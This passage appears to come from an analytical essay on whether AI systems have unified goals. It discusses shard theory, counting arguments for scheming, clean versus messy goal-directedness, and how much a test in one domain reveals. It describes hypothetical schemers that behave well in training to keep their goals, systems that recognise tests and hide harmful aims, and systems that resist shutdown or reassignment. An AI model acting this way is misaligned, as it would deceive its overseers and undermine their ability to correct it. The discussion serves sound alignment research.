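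In *Shard Theory – is it true for humans?*, Bose (2024) compares the theory with research on how people learn. She finds that its emphasis on context resembles conditioning, but that it leaves out top-down influences that may make values less tied to particular contexts. For example, a woman who decides she has been too timid might change how she plays chess and football in the same week, before she has been rewarded for it in either game.

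Language models that reason in writing may influence themselves in a similar way. If a model begins its reasoning in two different tasks by writing that it has to win, that sentence can affect every later step in both, even if training gave the network only local tendencies. The shared goal would then be partly in the text. To check this, researchers would have to change the sentence and see whether the model's actions change too.

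### Whether there is a goal to find

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, question whether a system has an underlying goal at all. They dispute an argument about scheming, which means behaving well in training to gain power later. The argument is that training is more likely to produce a schemer because many goals would give a system a reason to scheme, while only a few specific ones would make it behave well without scheming.

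Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning would show that networks can't learn to add. In one experiment, a network learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples, even though almost every function that fits those examples gets most of the 100 million possible problems wrong. Counting possibilities predicts what training will produce only if training is about equally likely to produce each of them.

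Someone could answer that goals are different, because a system's goal explains its behaviour and so comes first, a view Belrose and Pope call goal realism. They associate it with picturing a system as a "goal slot" and a separate engine that pursues whatever is in the slot. Their own view, goal reductionism, is that a system learns many heuristics that different contexts activate, and that to talk about its goals is to classify the resulting behaviour. Belrose later described this part of the essay as a fallback that readers who already reject the counting argument don't need.

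One objection to the slot is that a system able to pursue any goal would have to keep information that is useless for its present one, and it couldn't take shortcuts that work only for that goal. This also limits Wentworth's argument, since a general search saves space only if the tasks vary enough to make up for these inefficiencies.

Belrose and Pope also argue that even an explicit inner objective may reveal little about what a system pursues. They imagine a hospital system in which a language model proposes many plans for an operation, a classifier estimates how likely each is to lead to a malpractice lawsuit, and the system picks the plan with the lowest estimate. With enough plans to choose from, it might pick one in which staff keep cleaning the operating room and never operate. It would be unlikely to pick a plan to blackmail the administrators into cancelling all surgery, even if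 that would prevent lawsuits, because the classifier was trained on ordinary medical plans, and nothing in that training would lead it to give blackmail an especially low estimate.

The example shows that a system can store an objective without pursuing it flexibly. It is weaker evidence about inner goals in general, because this system only scores plans that something else has written. Belrose and Pope accept that real inner optimisers would be more complicated, but expect them to have the same basic weakness.

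Belrose and Pope's last objection uses an example from Fodor. A frog snaps at flies, but nearly all the small black dots around it are flies, so it could equally be aiming at black dots. Natural selection can't favour one aim over the other. Fodor took this as a problem for the theory of natural selection, while Belrose and Pope conclude that the frog has no aim that precise. They say that training, like evolution, only has to produce the right behaviour in situations the system is likely to encounter.

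The same problem arose in the corridor with the coin, and their answer works as long as the coin stays at the right-hand end. A designer who plans to use a system somewhere new wants to know what it will do when the flies and the dots no longer coincide. A reader in the Alignment Forum discussion of the essay raised a similar objection, citing human birth rates. Evolution produced behaviour that used to lead to plenty of children, but fertility has fallen to 0.78 children per woman in South Korea.

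A reductionist can still attribute goals in order to make predictions. Suppose a chess program has never promoted a pawn to a knight. A list of its past behaviours gives no reason to expect that it ever will, but someone who assumes it is trying to win can predict that it will do so in the rare positions where a knight is better than a queen. Belrose and Pope later said that they hadn't meant to deny that some AI systems will be well described as having goals. Rajcic and Søgaard, despite their doubts about measurement, also accept that we rely on attributing goals to complex agents to predict what they will do.

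The dispute about counting continued in the essay's comments after the release of GPT-5 in 2025. One commenter said that simpler goals should get more weight, and cited the fact that a little variation in the coin's position had been enough to correct the CoinRun agent. Another replied that, under any reasonable weighting, most of the goals that fit the training would still differ from the one the designers wanted. A third thought CoinRun was a poor guide because its agents can't scheme. A system that can scheme, they argued, would earn high reward in training whatever its goal was, so training would rule out few possible goals.

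### Clean and messy pursuit of a goal

Much of the worry about AI still applies to systems that have no separate component for a goal. In *“Clean” vs. “messy” goal-directedness*, Carlsmith calls a system's goal-directedness clean if its goal is separate from the beliefs and skills that serve it, and messy if it emerges from a tangle of heuristics, impulses and desires in which goals are hard to separate from abilities.

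Carlsmith suspects that people are somewhere in the middle. A person can work out how to do an unfamiliar task, often fairly well on the first try. But she may also walk past a jar of cookies and find herself taking one. A bond trader may do better by instinct than by reasoning about each trade, though the same instincts would fail her in another market. Carlsmith concludes that messiness is quite compatible with seeking power, since humans are messy and still seek power.

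He has also replied to Belrose and Pope that explicit goals belong in explanations of human behaviour. If he buys a ticket to New York because he wants to go there, he has a representation of that goal and of how the ticket serves it. In the terms used at the start, this gives the goal a causal role but doesn't require a slot. The same wish could also explain why he packs a coat.

Some arguments do depend on goals and skills being cleanly separable. In *The goal guarding hypothesis*, a section of his report, Carlsmith discusses the idea that once a system aims at reward, further training improves only its skills and leaves its goal unchanged. He says this makes most sense if training can alter skills and goals separately. Similarly, people often assume that a schemer would do its training tasks as well as a system that cares about them. Carlsmith imagines two applicants for a job on a factory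 farm. Bob loves animals and wants the wages for animal charities, while Fred enjoys doing the work efficiently. Bob will probably do the job worse, however hard he tries, because the compassion that makes him want the money also makes him hesitate while working.

Scheming may also require a cleaner goal than ordinary good behaviour does. A helpful model can earn much of its reward through local habits, but a schemer has to behave well because it calculates that doing so serves its goal, and be ready to stop when it no longer does. Carlsmith mostly sets aside how likely goal-directed models are so that he can compare different kinds of them. He admits that one of his top candidates for where the field's arguments might go wrong is their reliance on agents that look like utility maximisers.

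### What a test in one domain shows

The answer also affects how much developers can learn from testing. Suppose they think there is a 10 per cent chance that a new system has a harmful aim in any given domain, such as coding or medical advice, and they plan to use it in ten. Let $q$ be the probability that one aim, good or bad, covers all ten, and assume that otherwise the domains are independent. If a test always reveals a harmful aim in the domain it covers, then after a clean test in one domain, the chance of a harmful aim in another is

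$$0.1(1 - q).$$

| Probability of a shared aim ($q$) | Harmful in a second domain after one clean test | Harmful in at least one of ten, before testing | Harmful in all ten, before testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 65% | almost 0 |
| 0.5 | 5% | 38% | 5% |
| 1 | 0% | 10% | 10% |

If an AI system has separate aims in each domain, a test that finds no problem in coding is no evidence about its behavior in medicine, and the system is quite likely to be harmful in at least one domain. It is very unlikely to be harmful in all of them, and even then its aims in different domains might be unrelated. If the system has the same aims in every domain, one test provides as much evidence as ten, and a failure in one domain means a failure in all of them.

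The zero in the last row is correct only if the system does not hide its aim. Suppose a system with a harmful aim passes the test 80 per cent of the time because it recognises the test and behaves well. A pass then lowers the probability of a harmful aim only from 10 per cent to about 8. A system with a long-term goal that covers every domain has more reason to hide its aim than one with unrelated local aims, so the evidence is least reliable for systems with such a goal, although it would otherwise be most useful for them.

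### Long-range local objectives

A system whose objectives are all local could still be dangerous if some of them extend far into the future. A system whose only objective is to keep one website online for ten years could use money, spare computers and the ability to prevent people from switching it off. Ngo and colleagues use this kind of reasoning to argue that many different goals lead to seeking power. They note that a robot fetching coffee has a reason to survive only until it has fetched the coffee. How long an objective lasts, and how much of the world it concerns, matter more here than how many tasks it covers. A chess objective that scores only positions on the board gives a program no reason to acquire a second computer, unless the program also considers how its hardware affects the game.

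An objective generator wouldn't necessarily make such a system easier to control. If the engineers moved it to another job, it would get a new objective and might stop trying to keep the website online. But while its objective is still to keep the website online, it has a reason to prevent the move. Copies in ten different jobs would have ten different objectives, so they would be less likely to work together than copies with one shared goal, although they might still cooperate when doing so served all their objectives.

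Scheming, however, needs a goal that persists across at least one change of environment. Ngo and colleagues give the example of a system with a goal that conflicts with the reward in training. If the system is short-sighted, it acts on the goal at once, and training changes the goal. If it plans further ahead, it earns the reward, keeps its goal and acts on it after training ends. This works only if the system has the same goal during training and afterwards. A system whose generator returned one objective in training and another in use would have no reason during training to make sacrifices for an objective it did not yet have. The goal could be as narrow as the website, and doesn't have to cover both chess and football.
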